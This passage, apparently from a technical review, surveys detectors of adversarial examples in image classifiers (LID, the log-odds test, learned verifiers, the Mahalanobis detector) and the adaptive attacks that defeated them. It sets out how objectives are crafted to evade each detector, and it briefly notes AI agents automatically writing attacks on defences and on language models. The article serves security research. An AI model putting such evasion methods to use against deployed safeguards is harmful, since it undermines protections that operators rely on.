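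### Recommendations, and the limits of ten failures

Based on these results, Carlini and Wagner recommended that researchers test a new detector with strong attacks that take many steps, and use FGSM or JSMA only as a preliminary check. Researchers should also build an attack aimed at the detector itself and show that it fails. They should report the error rates described earlier, test on datasets besides MNIST, and publish their code. Most of the seven papers had followed none of this advice.

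The advice about adaptive attacks is the hardest to follow, because one successful attack refutes a claim of robustness but a failed attack shows only that this particular search found nothing. The dropout experiment shows that such a failure can be very weak evidence of robustness. Researchers who follow the advice must also try their best to break their own work, when a weak attempt would give them a more publishable result.

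Ten failures don't prove that detection is impossible, because a proof would have to cover every possible detector. Carlini and Wagner concluded that nobody knew of an intrinsic property that separates adversarial examples from ordinary images. Their conclusion was about the properties people had tried by 2017. They considered randomisation the most promising direction, and suggested that it might work if someone found a way to stop adversarial examples from transferring between networks.

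Carlini and Wagner's experiments also left combinations of measures largely untested. Hendrycks and Gimpel had argued that an attacker can fool any single measure but might struggle against several at once. Feinman and colleagues had combined density with dropout uncertainty because each catches attacks that the other misses. On CIFAR-10, the attack that continued past the class boundary lowered uncertainty in almost every case, but it also lowered density 98.8% of the time. Carlini and Wagner broke the two measures separately and did not report an attack on the combination. The general attack method extends easily to the combination, with one penalty for each measure, but the distortion such an attack would need can't be predicted from the separate results.

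## Detectors defeated after 2017, and how new ones are tested

Carlini and Wagner's advice to test every new detector with an adaptive attack took about three years to become common practice. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, estimate that almost no new defences were tested this way in 2017, a third were in 2018, and nearly all were by 2020. They then defeated thirteen recent defences, five of which include a detector. By that time, the adaptive attacks that researchers ran on their own detectors were often too weak to expose the flaws.

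### Local intrinsic dimensionality

In 2018, Xingjun Ma and colleagues proposed recognising adversarial examples by their local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), an estimate of how many dimensions the data fill around a point. The estimate depends on how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. Doubling the radius around a point doubles the number of neighbours if the data are spread evenly along a line, quadruples it on a plane, and multiplies it by 2ᵈ in d dimensions. An attack that pushes an image off the data manifold moves it into a space with many more dimensions, so the image's LID should rise.

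Let r₁ to r_k be the distances from x to its k nearest neighbours, in increasing order. The estimate is

LID(x) = −1 / [average of ln(rᵢ/r_k) over the k neighbours].

For neighbours at distances of 1, 2, 3 and 4, the ratios are 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Their logarithms are −1.386, −0.693, −0.288 and 0, which average −0.592, so the estimate is 1.7.

| Distances to the four nearest neighbours | Estimated LID |
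|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 (evenly spread along a line) | 1.7 |
| 2, 2.83, 3.46, 4 (evenly spread over a plane) | 3.4 |
| 3.4, 3.7, 3.9, 4 (all at nearly the same distance) | 15.0 |

The estimates for the line and the plane are too high because they use only four neighbours. With 100 evenly spread neighbours, the estimate for the line would be 1.03.

Ma and colleagues measured distances between features instead of pixels and took the neighbours from a small batch of clean images. This gave one LID value for each layer, and a logistic regression classifier combined the values into a decision. They found that LID was significantly larger for adversarial examples from existing attacks than for clean images, and that a detector trained on examples from one attack also recognised those from others. They also tried an adaptive attack that added a penalty for high LID to the Carlini-Wagner objective,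 but it never succeeded.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, took the Carlini-Wagner attack's complete failure against the LID detector as a sign that something was wrong with the attack. The attack has no distance limit, so it should always succeed eventually, if only by changing the image beyond recognition. It failed because LID depends on which images are the nearest neighbours, and these change as the attack alters the image. The gradient is computed as if the current neighbours were fixed, so it is a poor guide to which changes would lower the LID.

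An attack that ignored the detector was enough, so they didn't need to repair the adaptive one. They generated adversarial examples that the classifier mislabelled with high confidence. The attack reduced the classifier's accuracy to 2% within an ℓ∞ budget of 0.015, or about 4/255. The detector caught only 3% of the attacked images and wrongly flagged 2% of unaltered test images.

Ma and colleagues had said that they meant LID as a tool for studying adversarial examples, not as a defence. But the result also weakens the case for using LID to describe adversarial examples, since it suggests that high LID values are a by-product of certain attacks.

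Athalye and colleagues list other signs that an attack has failed for technical reasons:

- A single-step attack does better than one with many steps.
- An attacker who can't see inside the network does better than one who can.
- Random search finds adversarial examples that the gradient search missed.
- A larger perturbation budget doesn't raise the success rate.

### The log-odds test

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds Are Odd*, proposed a detector that adds random noise to an image and measures how the logits change. They had observed that a typical adversarial example is surrounded by images that the network labels correctly. A little noise should therefore partly undo the attack and raise the logit of the true class relative to that of the predicted class.

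For an image x with predicted class y, the test computes the following quantity for every other class i:

average over noise δ of [Z(x + δ)ᵢ − Z(x + δ)_y] − [Z(x)ᵢ − Z(x)_y].

Suppose a network labels an attacked picture of a cat "dog", with a logit of 10 for dog and 6 for cat, so cat trails by 4. If the noisy copies average 7 for dog and 8 for cat, cat leads by 1 and has gained 5. On a clean picture of a dog, cat might trail by 6 before the noise and by 5.5 after it, a gain of only 0.5. The test compares each gain with the usual gains on clean images for the same pair of classes. It flags the image if any gain is too large and takes the class that gained as the correct label.

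Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, cite a claimed true positive rate of 99% at a 1% false positive rate on CIFAR-10. They confirmed that the test works well against a fixed attack. They also built a stronger version, a small neural network that takes the same logits, with and without noise, and learns which patterns in them indicate an adversarial input.

The table shows the true positive rates of both detectors at a 5% false positive rate and an attack budget of 8/255. It uses the noise level at which both worked best against the fixed attack.

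| Attack | Log-odds test | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed attack | 99.9% | 100% |
| Attack meant to survive noise | 48.8% | 93.5% |
| Logit mimicry | 2.2% | 1.6% |

Roth and colleagues had suggested the attack meant to survive noise for an attacker who knows about the test. It keeps the wrong label from changing when noise is added, but the logits still look abnormal in other ways. In logit mimicry, the attacker instead makes the logits resemble those of real images of the target class, both with and without noise. The test detects 2.2% of the resulting images, fewer than it would catch by flagging 5% of all images at random.

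Hosseini and colleagues then tried to repair the trained network by retraining it on mimicry examples. It caught 62.7% of them, but a new attack aimed at the retrained network reduced detection to 1.7%. After 25 rounds of alternating attacks and retraining, the network caught 83.1% of ordinary mimicry examples but only 2.9% of those designed to evade it.

They concluded that the statistics of logits cannot be used to detect adversarial examples. They tested only a small detector attached to an ordinary classifier, so the experiment supports the conclusion only for that setup. The classifier itself never changed during the 25 rounds, so an attacker could still produce almost any logits with a small change to the image. Tramèr and colleagues point out that matching the logits of another class is much harder when the classifier has had adversarial training, and they left open how well the log-odds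 test works on such a classifier.

### Five detectors and their developers' own tests

The thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues defeated had all appeared at leading machine-learning conferences, and almost all came with some adaptive evaluation. Five of them detect or reject suspicious inputs:

- The **log-odds test** is the detector described above.
- A **generative classifier** models how images of each class arise, and rejects an image if its class probabilities are unusual for the predicted class.
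- **Temporal dependency** protects speech recognition. It transcribes the first part of a recording separately and checks that the result matches the start of the full transcript.
- **Asymmetrical adversarial training** trains one detector per class to reject perturbed images of other classes. One version uses these detectors to check an ordinary classifier, and the other uses them as the classifier.
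- The **noise and step-count test** rejects an image if random noise changes the network's predictions too much, or if an attack needs too many steps to change its label.

| Detector | Developers' result | Result of the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds test | 71.4% of attacks detected | none detected |
| Generative classifier, CIFAR-10 | some accuracy left even at 25/255 | every attack succeeded at 8/255 |
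| Temporal dependency | some attacks failed even with unlimited distortion | every attack succeeded, with a median distortion of 46, compared with 41 without the detector |
| Asymmetrical training, checking a classifier | 30% robust accuracy | 11% |
| Asymmetrical training, as the classifier | 55% robust accuracy | 37% |
| Noise and step-count test, CIFAR-10 | 8.5% or 32% of attacks succeeded in one setting, depending on the attack's objective | every attack succeeded, none detected |

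(The distortion of the recordings is the largest change to any sample, on a scale with 65,536 levels. The results for asymmetrical training are at a 5% false positive rate.)

The most common fault was an objective that didn't match what the attacker needed. The suggested attack on the log-odds test made images that were robust to noise but classified with abnormally high confidence, and the test reacts to both. The attack on asymmetrical training used part of its limited perturbation budget to raise the scores of all the wrong classes' detectors, although only the predicted class's detector decides whether to accept an image. Tramèr and colleagues call such objectives inconsistent, because even optimizing them perfectly may not produce a successful attack.

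Another problem was that the original attacks were too complex. The generative classifier adds up four scores for each class, and standard attacks targeted all four together, though only one turned out to matter. The developers' own attack on the noise and step-count test combined four goals in one objective without weighting all of them separately, so one goal probably dominated the others. The attacks that worked were simpler in every case than those in the original papers.

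Some evaluations also had faults in their code or showed signs of them. In the noise and step-count test, the developers' version of PGD omitted a standard operation that keeps the steps the same size. The detector uses the same code to count steps, so the omission probably weakened both the detector and the attack on it. The temporal dependency evaluation showed the same sign of a fault as LID's: an attack with unlimited distortion sometimes failed, when it should always succeed. Tramèr and colleagues couldn't confirm the cause because the developers hadn't released the code for their attack.

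The noise and step-count test also illustrates why adding a second measure makes a detector harder to fool only if few adversarial examples satisfy both. The noise check rejects images close to the boundary between classes, and the step-count check rejects images far from it. Ordinary attacks tend to produce one kind or the other. The Carlini-Wagner attack stops just past the boundary, while PGD continues until the classifier makes an abnormally confident error. But clean images have to pass both checks, so there must be a range of distances in between that passes, and the new attack found adversarial examples in that range.

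Asymmetrical adversarial training held up best. Tramèr and colleagues had expected it to survive because the design was simple and its developers seemed to have done everything right. Attacks with more steps and restarts lowered its accuracy by only another percentage point, so the remaining robustness is probably real. But the better version's robust accuracy, 37%, was lower than that of ordinary adversarial training, which needs no detector.

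None of these attacks required new techniques. Tramèr and colleagues therefore described the problem as one of method, and suspected that researchers had copied adaptive attacks from earlier papers without changing them for the new defence. They warned against using their own attacks as templates, since for any attack someone can build a weak defence that happens to stop it.

### Automating the attack

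Tramèr and colleagues also insisted that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because each must suit a particular defence. They had in mind fixed tools such as AutoAttack, which can't be applied directly to many detectors. AI agents can instead write a new attack for each defence. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving agents the paper and code for a published defence and asking for a program that defeats it. In the final version (July 2025), the best combination of agents broke 37% of defences in their original research code and 87% of simplified versions written for teaching.

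These scores cover defences of all kinds, not just detectors, and they predate the much stronger models of 2026. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents designed attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods, mostly by recombining those methods' ideas. Researchers could use agents the same way to test image detectors, which would weaken the excuse that a thorough adaptive attack takes too much work.

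### Tests of detectors in 2025 and 2026

Many recent papers test whether a detector trained on one attack also recognises others. *NeuroTrace* (2026) examines how information flows through a network as it classifies an image. Its main experiments cover training and testing on a single attack, training on a mixture of attacks, and transfer between attacks that use the network's internal workings and attacks that don't. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) tests a detector for vision-language models on new datasets and new attacks. It sets the threshold in advance, as an operator would have to, for a 2% false positive rate on clean images.

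Such tests are useful because a detector must recognise more than the attack it was trained on. But they still use fixed attacks. The LID detector passed a similar test, recognising attacks it hadn't trained on, but later missed almost every high-confidence adversarial example.

Detectors still commonly score high against standard attacks, but these scores are weak evidence of how they would perform against adaptive attacks. *GradID* (2025) revives intrinsic dimensionality and applies it to a network's gradients instead of its features. It reports detecting at least 92.7% of adversarial CIFAR-10 images from each of five standard attacks. *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts* (2026) tests its detector on CIFAR images against FGSM, a multi-step version of FGSM, the Carlini-Wagner attack and DeepFool, all from 2017 or earlier. It still lists LID among existing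 detection methods.

Other recent work does include adaptive attacks, as Zhou and colleagues did when testing USAD. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) combines standard tests, tests on unfamiliar attacks and an adaptive evaluation. In one set of results against the Carlini-Wagner attack, detectors trained on that attack reached an AUROC of 97.5% to 99.7%, and detectors trained only on PGD reached 92.1% to 97.1%. *GraphRectify* (2026), which transfers a detector from one network to another, uses only adaptive attacks in its final evaluation. It tests every version of the detector with the same images and random starting points, so that differences between versions don't come from chance.

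### A verifier trained against adaptive attacks

The two researchers behind GraphRectify published a more detailed adaptive evaluation in November 2026. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, leave the original classifier unchanged and train a second network, the verifier, to check its answers. The verifier starts as a copy of the classifier and outputs its own probability for each class. If the classifier predicts class ŷ, the suspicion score is

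A(x) = 1 − (the verifier's probability for ŷ).

If the classifier answers "cat", the score is 0.1 when the verifier gives "cat" a probability of 0.9, and 0.8 when the verifier gives it 0.2. Each predicted class has its own threshold, set so that about 5% of clean images score above it.

The verifier's training includes adversarial examples that fool the classifier, are also aimed at the verifier, and produce internal activations similar to those of real images of the wrong class. The verifier learns to give these images their original labels, which makes it an adversarially trained classifier. The system rejects an image when the two networks' outputs differ enough, and otherwise uses the original classifier's answer. On clean CIFAR-10 images, the verifier is 85.7% accurate, compared with 93.4% for the original classifier.

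To test the verifier, Vashagh and Razavi-Far collected 1,000 successful adversarial examples for each attack, all designed to fool the classifier and evade the verifier. They repeated the experiment with three separately trained systems. On CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the verifier caught 38.8% of PGD examples at a 5% false positive rate and 21.5% at 1%. Its AUROC was 79.1%. With separate thresholds for each class, it rejected about 43% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 5.55% of clean images.

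Two other ℓ∞ attacks, which the verifier wasn't trained on, gave almost the same results, with detection rates of 38.6% and 39.0%. But both are closely related to PGD. Tramèr and colleagues had warned that similar attacks tend to succeed or fail together, so a quite different ℓ∞ attack might still do better.

At these rates, the verifier would catch only about 39 of the 100 attacks in the earlier stream of 100,000 inputs, and it would raise about 5,000 false alarms. The system also doesn't clearly outperform adversarial training alone. Nearly every attack fooled the unprotected classifier, so under attack the system correctly classifies or rejects roughly 40% of images. Mądry and colleagues' 2017 classifier labelled 46% correctly at the same budget. The verifier's advantage is that the classifier keeps its higher accuracy on clean images, apart from the 5% or so that the system wrongly rejects.

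The verifier did far worse when the attacker used a different distance measure. Against a Carlini-Wagner-style attack with an ℓ2 limit of 3, it caught only 2.7% of adversarial CIFAR-10 images at a 5% false positive rate. It had trained only on ℓ∞ attacks, but the size of the limit probably matters too. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 distance of 1.74, so a limit of 3 allows considerably larger changes than any in the verifier's training.

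The results on the other two datasets fit this explanation. The verifier caught 2.4% of the ℓ2 attacks on SVHN, whose images are the same size as those in CIFAR-10. It caught 62.0% on STL-10, which contains larger photographs, originally 96 by 96 pixels. At that size, an ℓ2 distance of 3 is less than 5/255 per value if spread evenly. A fair comparison of the two distance measures would need several budgets for each.

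Vashagh and Razavi-Far also attacked four simpler detectors, each with an attack aimed at its score. One uses the classifier's confidence, and another uses its energy, a score computed from all the logits. A third uses a simplified Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's features are from those of the training images. The fourth is a logistic regression trained on the network's internal activations. The table gives true positive rates at a 5% false positive rate for attacks with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

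| Detector | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier | 38.8% | 41.7% | 46.9% |
| Confidence | 0.5% | 2.3% | 0.0% |
| Energy | 0.6% | 2.4% | 0.1% |
| Simplified Mahalanobis distance | 0.0% | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| Logistic regression on inner activity | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

On CIFAR-10, the four simpler detectors had AUROCs between 0.6% and 3.0%, far worse than guessing, so the attacker made the adversarial images look more ordinary to them than almost all clean ones.

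The comparison favours the verifier, since none of the other detectors had trained against adaptive attacks. When Vashagh and Razavi-Far removed this training from the verifier, its AUROC on CIFAR-10 fell from 81.7% to 1.0% and it accepted 99.8% of the attacks, which made it as weak as the others. Removing only the requirement that training examples resemble the wrong class internally raised the AUROC from 79.1% to 83.2%, but made the verifier less accurate on clean images.

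## The Mahalanobis detector

The simplified Mahalanobis distance that caught none of the adaptive attacks on CIFAR-10 comes from the best-known joint detector, which Lee, Lee and colleagues introduced in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018). They observed that most earlier detectors had been tested on unfamiliar images or on adversarial ones, but not both, and proposed one score to detect both. It works with any trained classifier without changing its weights. Researchers still use it as a baseline for detecting attacks, for example in *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026).

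### Computing the score

The detector describes each class by a bell-shaped cloud of features and measures how far a new image falls from the nearest cloud.

1. Run the training images through the network and record their features f(x). For each class c, average the features to get the class mean μ_c. Then subtract from each image's features the mean of its class, and compute from the remainders one covariance matrix Σ, which all classes share.
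2. For a new image x, find the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class: D(x) = min over c of (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c). Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ makes a deviation count for more in directions where clean features hardly vary.
3. Move every pixel value by a small step in the direction that reduces D, and measure the distance again. This is an FGSM step used to make the image look more typical. It lowers the distance for any image, but in practice it also widens the gap between clean and unfamiliar ones.
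4. Repeat the procedure at several inner layers, each with its own means and covariance matrix. This gives one distance D_ℓ per layer.
5. Add the distances up with a weight α_ℓ for each layer, and flag the image if the total passes a threshold.

The means and covariances come from the training data alone, but Lee and colleagues fitted the weights by logistic regression on examples of both clean images and adversarial or out-of-distribution ones. They also used such examples to choose the size of the pixel step.

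### An example in two dimensions

Suppose a network has only two features and two classes, with the cat mean at (0, 0) and the dog mean at (4, 3). In both classes, the first feature has a standard deviation of 3, the second has a standard deviation of 0.5, and the two are uncorrelated. The squared Mahalanobis distance from an input's features to a class mean is then (difference in the first feature)²/9 + (difference in the second)²/0.25.

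| Point | Squared Euclidean distance to cat, dog | Squared Mahalanobis distance to cat, dog |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) | 16, 9 | 1.8, 36 |
| (0, −2) | 4, 41 | 16, 101.8 |

By Euclidean distance, (4, 0) is closer to the dogs, and it is more unusual than (0, −2) because it is further from its nearest class. By Mahalanobis distance, (4, 0) is an ordinary cat, since cats often differ by 4 in the first feature. The point (0, −2) is now the unusual one, because it lies four standard deviations from the cats in the second feature, which barely varies.

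### The link to softmax

Lee and colleagues justified the bell-shaped clouds by showing that they lead to the same formula as a softmax classifier. Let z stand for the features of an image, and let β_c be the share of images that belong to class c. If each class follows a multivariate bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with mean μ_c and the shared covariance Σ, the log of the class's density times its share is, up to a constant,

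−½ zᵀΣ⁻¹z + μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹z − ½ μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c + log β_c.

The first term is the same for every class, so it cancels when Bayes' rule turns these values into class probabilities. The rest is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, with weights Σ⁻¹μ_c. The last layer of an ordinary network computes its logits in this form. If each class had its own covariance matrix, the first term would differ between classes and wouldn't cancel.

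Gaussian classes with a shared covariance imply a softmax classifier, but the converse doesn't hold, because multiplying every class's density by the same function of z would leave the probabilities unchanged. Lee and colleagues therefore concluded only that the features "might" be Gaussian. They also checked that assigning each image to the class with the nearest mean works about as well as using the network's own output. For a ResNet (a common convolutional design) trained on CIFAR-10, the nearest mean was right 94.1% of the time and softmax 93.6%. That test depends on which mean is nearest, so it is weak evidence about the shape of each class's distribution.

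The cancelled term also explains why a distance can provide information that the classifier's confidence does not. If the point (4, 0) from the example moves to (4, −10), the cat logit's lead over the dog logit grows from 17 to 137, so the classifier's confidence in the cat class increases. But the squared distance to the cat mean also increases, from 1.8 to 402.

### Results on both kinds of input

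The main example with unfamiliar images is the CIFAR-10 ResNet shown house numbers from SVHN. The table gives the share of SVHN images flagged when 95% of clean images pass. ODIN, the detector from the 2017 paper *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, works on the softmax output.

| Detector | SVHN images flagged |
|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 32.5% |
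| ODIN | 86.6% |
| Mahalanobis distance, last layer only | 54.5% |
| with the pixel step | 92.3% |
| with all layers | 91.5% |
| with both | 96.4% |

Without the two additions, the Mahalanobis distance does worse than ODIN. Most of the detector's advantage comes from these additions, which Lee and colleagues tuned on 1,000 clean images and 1,000 images from SVHN itself.

For adversarial images, they compared the detector with local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), the leading method at the time. These are AUROCs for the same network. The BIM attack repeats FGSM in small steps.

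| Attack | LID | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis, fitted on FGSM only |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 99.7% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| BIM | 96.3% | 99.6% | 98.9% |
| DeepFool | 88.5% | 91.6% | 78.1% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 82.2% | 95.8% | 93.9% |

The paper's introduction reports that the true negative rate on Carlini-Wagner attacks rises to 95.8%, which there means the share of attacks caught while 95% of clean images pass. The results table labels the same figure as an AUROC. If the scores of clean and attacked images followed two bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 95.8% would mean catching about 79% of attacks at a 5% false positive rate, and about 55% at 1%.

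### One score, separate weights

The framework is unified, as the title says, in that it uses the same distance for both problems. But the 96.4% and the 95.8% come from two detectors with different weights, one fitted on SVHN images and the other on Carlini-Wagner attacks. An operator who doesn't know which kind of input to expect has to choose one set of weights.

Lee and colleagues ran a test closer to that situation. They tuned everything on clean images and FGSM attacks, then measured how many unfamiliar images the detector flagged, again with 95% of clean images passing. CIFAR-100 is similar to CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, and TinyImageNet and LSUN contain shrunken photographs of objects and scenes. All the networks are ResNets.

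| Network trained on | Unfamiliar images | Tuned on those images | Tuned on FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 96.4% | 75.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 97.1% | 95.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 98.9% | 98.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 91.9% | 41.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | 90.9% | 70.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 90.9% | 56.6% |

So weights learned from attacks sometimes transfer to unfamiliar images almost perfectly and sometimes lose more than half of the detections. The loss also depends on the network. With a DenseNet, another convolutional design, the result for CIFAR-10 against SVHN fell only from 90.8% to 89.6%. Lee and colleagues presented this experiment as evidence of robustness, and it does show robustness relative to ODIN, which caught 12.2% of SVHN images on the CIFAR-100 ResNet when tuned in the same way. They did not report the reverse test, in which weights fitted on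 unfamiliar images are used to detect attacks.

Weights can fail to transfer even from one set of unfamiliar images to another. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, fitted the detector for the CIFAR-100 ResNet on SVHN and tested it on LSUN. Its AUROC was 43.4%, worse than guessing, compared with 98.2% when they fitted it on LSUN. Weights fitted on LSUN gave 92.5% on SVHN. For this reason some later users dropped the weighted sum. *Natural Attribute-based Shift Detection* (2021) omits the sum because it needs explicit out-of-distribution data, which can bias a detector towards that data.

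Without the weights, the distance can still help detect both adversarial and out-of-distribution inputs. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) tested a Mahalanobis detector on a CIFAR-10 ResNet, with the threshold set on clean images alone. At a 5% false positive rate, the detector flagged 98% of PGD attacks and 70% of SVHN images, while softmax confidence flagged none of the attacks and 53% of the SVHN images. The attacks were fixed, but the detector was built without any adversarial or out-of-distribution examples.

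### Why the distance works

Kamoi and Kobayashi doubted the original explanation for the detector's success. A softmax layer compares features with its weights mainly by their angle, so the features of each class spread outwards from the centre in a different direction, and a single shared covariance can't describe them all. The detector was still the best available, so they looked for the part of the Mahalanobis distance that accounts for its performance.

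The squared distance is a sum over principal components, Σ yᵢ²/λᵢ, where yᵢ is the image's deviation along component i and λᵢ is the variance of clean features along it. In the CIFAR-10 ResNet, nine of the 512 components hold about 70% of the variance. Kamoi and Kobayashi measured how useful different components are for classifying images and for detecting SVHN.

| Components | Classification accuracy | AUROC for SVHN |
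|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 94.1% | 93.9% |
| First 9 | 94.1% | 88.1% |
| Other 503 | 20.5% | 94.1% |

(Only the detection test subtracted the class means before finding the components, so the two sets of components are not quite identical.)

The nine components that carry all the information about the class are less useful for detection than the others, so the detector relies on directions that the classifier hardly uses. The classes are largely unnecessary too. A distance to the overall mean of the features, with one covariance for the whole training set, also had an AUROC of 93.9%. This version did about as well against most attacks, though on the CIFAR-100 ResNet its AUROC against DeepFool was 73.5%, compared with 85.3% for the original.

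Both SVHN images and FGSM examples varied more than clean images along the low-variance components. This is the best evidence so far that unfamiliar and attacked images can share a signal, at least when the attacker isn't trying to hide it. In *MaRS* (2026), which applies a Mahalanobis score to medical images, unfamiliar images also stand out mostly along low-variance directions.

### Inputs that resemble the training data

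House numbers look nothing like animals and vehicles. When the unfamiliar images are more similar to the training data, the same low-variance directions make detection worse.

In *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) trained a network on CIFAR-100 and used CIFAR-10, which has different classes but the same style, as the unfamiliar set. The last-layer distance had an AUROC of 74.9%, below the 80.1% of plain softmax confidence. The unfamiliar images differed from clean ones only along the 120 or so components with the most variance. Because the distance adds up all the components, the many uninformative ones obscured this difference.

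Their remedy is the relative Mahalanobis distance. It fits one more Gaussian to all the training features, regardless of class, and subtracts the distance to that Gaussian from the distance to each class. Components that are the same for every class contribute nearly equally to both distances and cancel. In a simulation where only one component held any signal, this raised the AUROC from 83.1% to 100%. On the real images it rose to 81.0%, barely better than confidence. When they fine-tuned a large pre-trained network on CIFAR-100, the ordinary distance reached 94.4% and the relative one 93.1%, so a better network made the fix unnecessary.

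Ren and colleagues seem to disagree with Kamoi and Kobayashi about which directions carry the signal, but the two groups tested different networks on different unfamiliar images. In *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025) found both patterns among modern image networks. Some needed only a few high-variance directions to detect best, while one vision transformer did best with mainly low-variance ones.

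### Repairs since 2025

Müller and Hein (2025) present the simplest and most effective repair in *Mahalanobis++*. They investigated why the last-layer distance works well on some ImageNet networks and badly on others. They compared two networks of similar quality on NINCO, a set of unfamiliar images from which its makers had removed stray examples of ImageNet classes. With the threshold set to pass 95% of clean images, as in all results below, the more accurate network missed 58.2% of the NINCO images and the other missed 31.3%.

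They traced the problem to the length of the feature vector, ‖f(x)‖. If the features were Gaussian in a thousand or so dimensions, the lengths within a class would be nearly equal. In the poor detectors, they varied widely both within and between classes, and the distance mostly followed the length. An unfamiliar image that activates the network only weakly, such as a plain black square, has a short feature vector and therefore a small distance, so it can pass as a normal photograph.

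Müller and Hein divide every feature list by its length before computing the means, the covariance and the distance. For the worse of the two networks, the share of NINCO images missed fell from 58.2% to 31.3%. That network had also failed 10 of 17 tests with simple synthetic images, missing at least 10% of the images in each failed test, and with normalisation it failed none. Averaged over 44 networks and five unfamiliar sets, the share of images missed fell from 42.5% to 34.9%. Normalising didn't help the few networks whose feature lengths were already well behaved.

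Several groups have built on this:

- Janiak and colleagues divide by ‖f(x)‖ raised to a power β, so that 0 leaves the features alone and 1 normalises them fully. They choose β for each network from the geometry of clean features, without any unfamiliar images. Over 12 networks, the average share missed was 37.2% with the original features, 36.0% with full normalisation and 35.3% with the chosen power.
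- *MahaVar* (2026) adds a term for how much an image's distances to the various classes differ from one another. The term improves the score but is a poor detector alone.
- Hossain, Bhuian and colleagues (2026), in *MM++*, bring back the inner layers without the fitted weights. They normalise the features of a few selected layers, join them into one long list and compute a single distance with a single covariance matrix.

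The last of these addresses the weakness in Lee and colleagues' claim that one detector can catch both kinds of input. A weighted sum treats each layer separately, so it can miss an image whose features look ordinary at every layer but occur in a combination that no training class shows. The joint covariance matrix captures such combinations. It also replaces the weights, and Hossain and colleagues select the layers using only clean data, so they build the detector without any examples of anomalies.

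All this work is about unfamiliar images. Neither Müller and Hein nor Janiak and colleagues tested their repairs on adversarial examples, which the detector was also meant to catch, so the repairs that improved its detection of unfamiliar images may or may not help it detect adversarial ones.

### Adaptive attacks

Lee and colleagues' main experiments used fixed attacks. In an appendix, they tried an attacker who knows the class means and the covariance. The attacker searched for "garbage" images with the smallest possible distance to a target class, first in the last layer and then in several layers at once. The resulting images looked like random noise. The classifier put them in the target class, but the detector distinguished them from clean images better than rival detectors did. Lee and colleagues concluded that the detector was robust. Tramèr later worked out what level of classifier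 robustness such a claim would imply.

The experiment can't support that conclusion. The attacker could change an image without limit, and an ordinary photograph of the target class would have passed the detector. The attack could have produced such a photograph but returned detectable noise, so its search failed, which is the warning sign that Athalye and colleagues described for LID. The attack also didn't start from a real image and try to stay close to it, as it must to produce an adversarial example.

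Kamoi and Kobayashi's analysis suggests that attackers may be able to evade the Mahalanobis score. They describe the score as a powerful variant of an approach based on Li and Li's observations of a layer's last principal components. Li and Li had abandoned their own version because an attacker could erase the traces they had observed there.

Later attacks had mixed success at first. In *Adversarial Sample Detection Through Neural Network Transport Dynamics* (2023), an adaptive attack made a Mahalanobis detector miss 25.7% of the adversarial images it had previously caught. Stronger attacks, such as Vashagh and Razavi-Far's, did much better.

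Borji shows how little the evasion can cost, though with a different kind of image. These images carry a large change, with an ℓ2 length of about 12, and the classifier keeps its correct label although people can no longer tell what the picture shows. The Mahalanobis detector flagged all of them. Borji then added the distance to the attack's objective with a small weight λ:

classification error + λ × (Mahalanobis distance).

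For λ between 0.001 and 0.02, the detector flagged none of the images, and at least 99% of them kept their label. The images also passed a second detector fitted on separate data, so the attacker didn't need the exact means and covariance. An attack on two layers together evaded both the version of the detector with a shared covariance and the version with a separate covariance for each class. The attack began to fail at larger values of λ, and at 0.05 only 77% of the images kept their label.

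A change of this size is far larger than the usual budgets allow, and neither Borji nor Vashagh and Razavi-Far attacked the complete 2018 detector, including its pixel step and fitted weights. Still, the pixel step and the weighted sum are further calculations on the same distances, and an attacker can include or approximate them. *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), which compares detectors on medical scans, also concludes that the Mahalanobis distance detects typical attacks well but remains vulnerable to attacks that adapt to its features.

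## Later joint detectors, and novelty detectors tried on adversarial images

Lee and colleagues fitted their detector on examples of the attacks or unfamiliar images it was supposed to catch. *A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers* (Raghuram, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2020) introduced JTLA (joint statistical testing across layers for anomalies), a detector designed to work without such examples. It needs only a trained classifier and a set of clean, labelled images that the classifier didn't train on.

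JTLA compares each input with individual classes instead of with the clean data as a whole. An attacked photograph of a dog may look ordinary among images in general, because it differs so little from a real one. But if the network labels it "cat", it should look odd among cats and still fairly typical among dogs.

### A p-value for every layer

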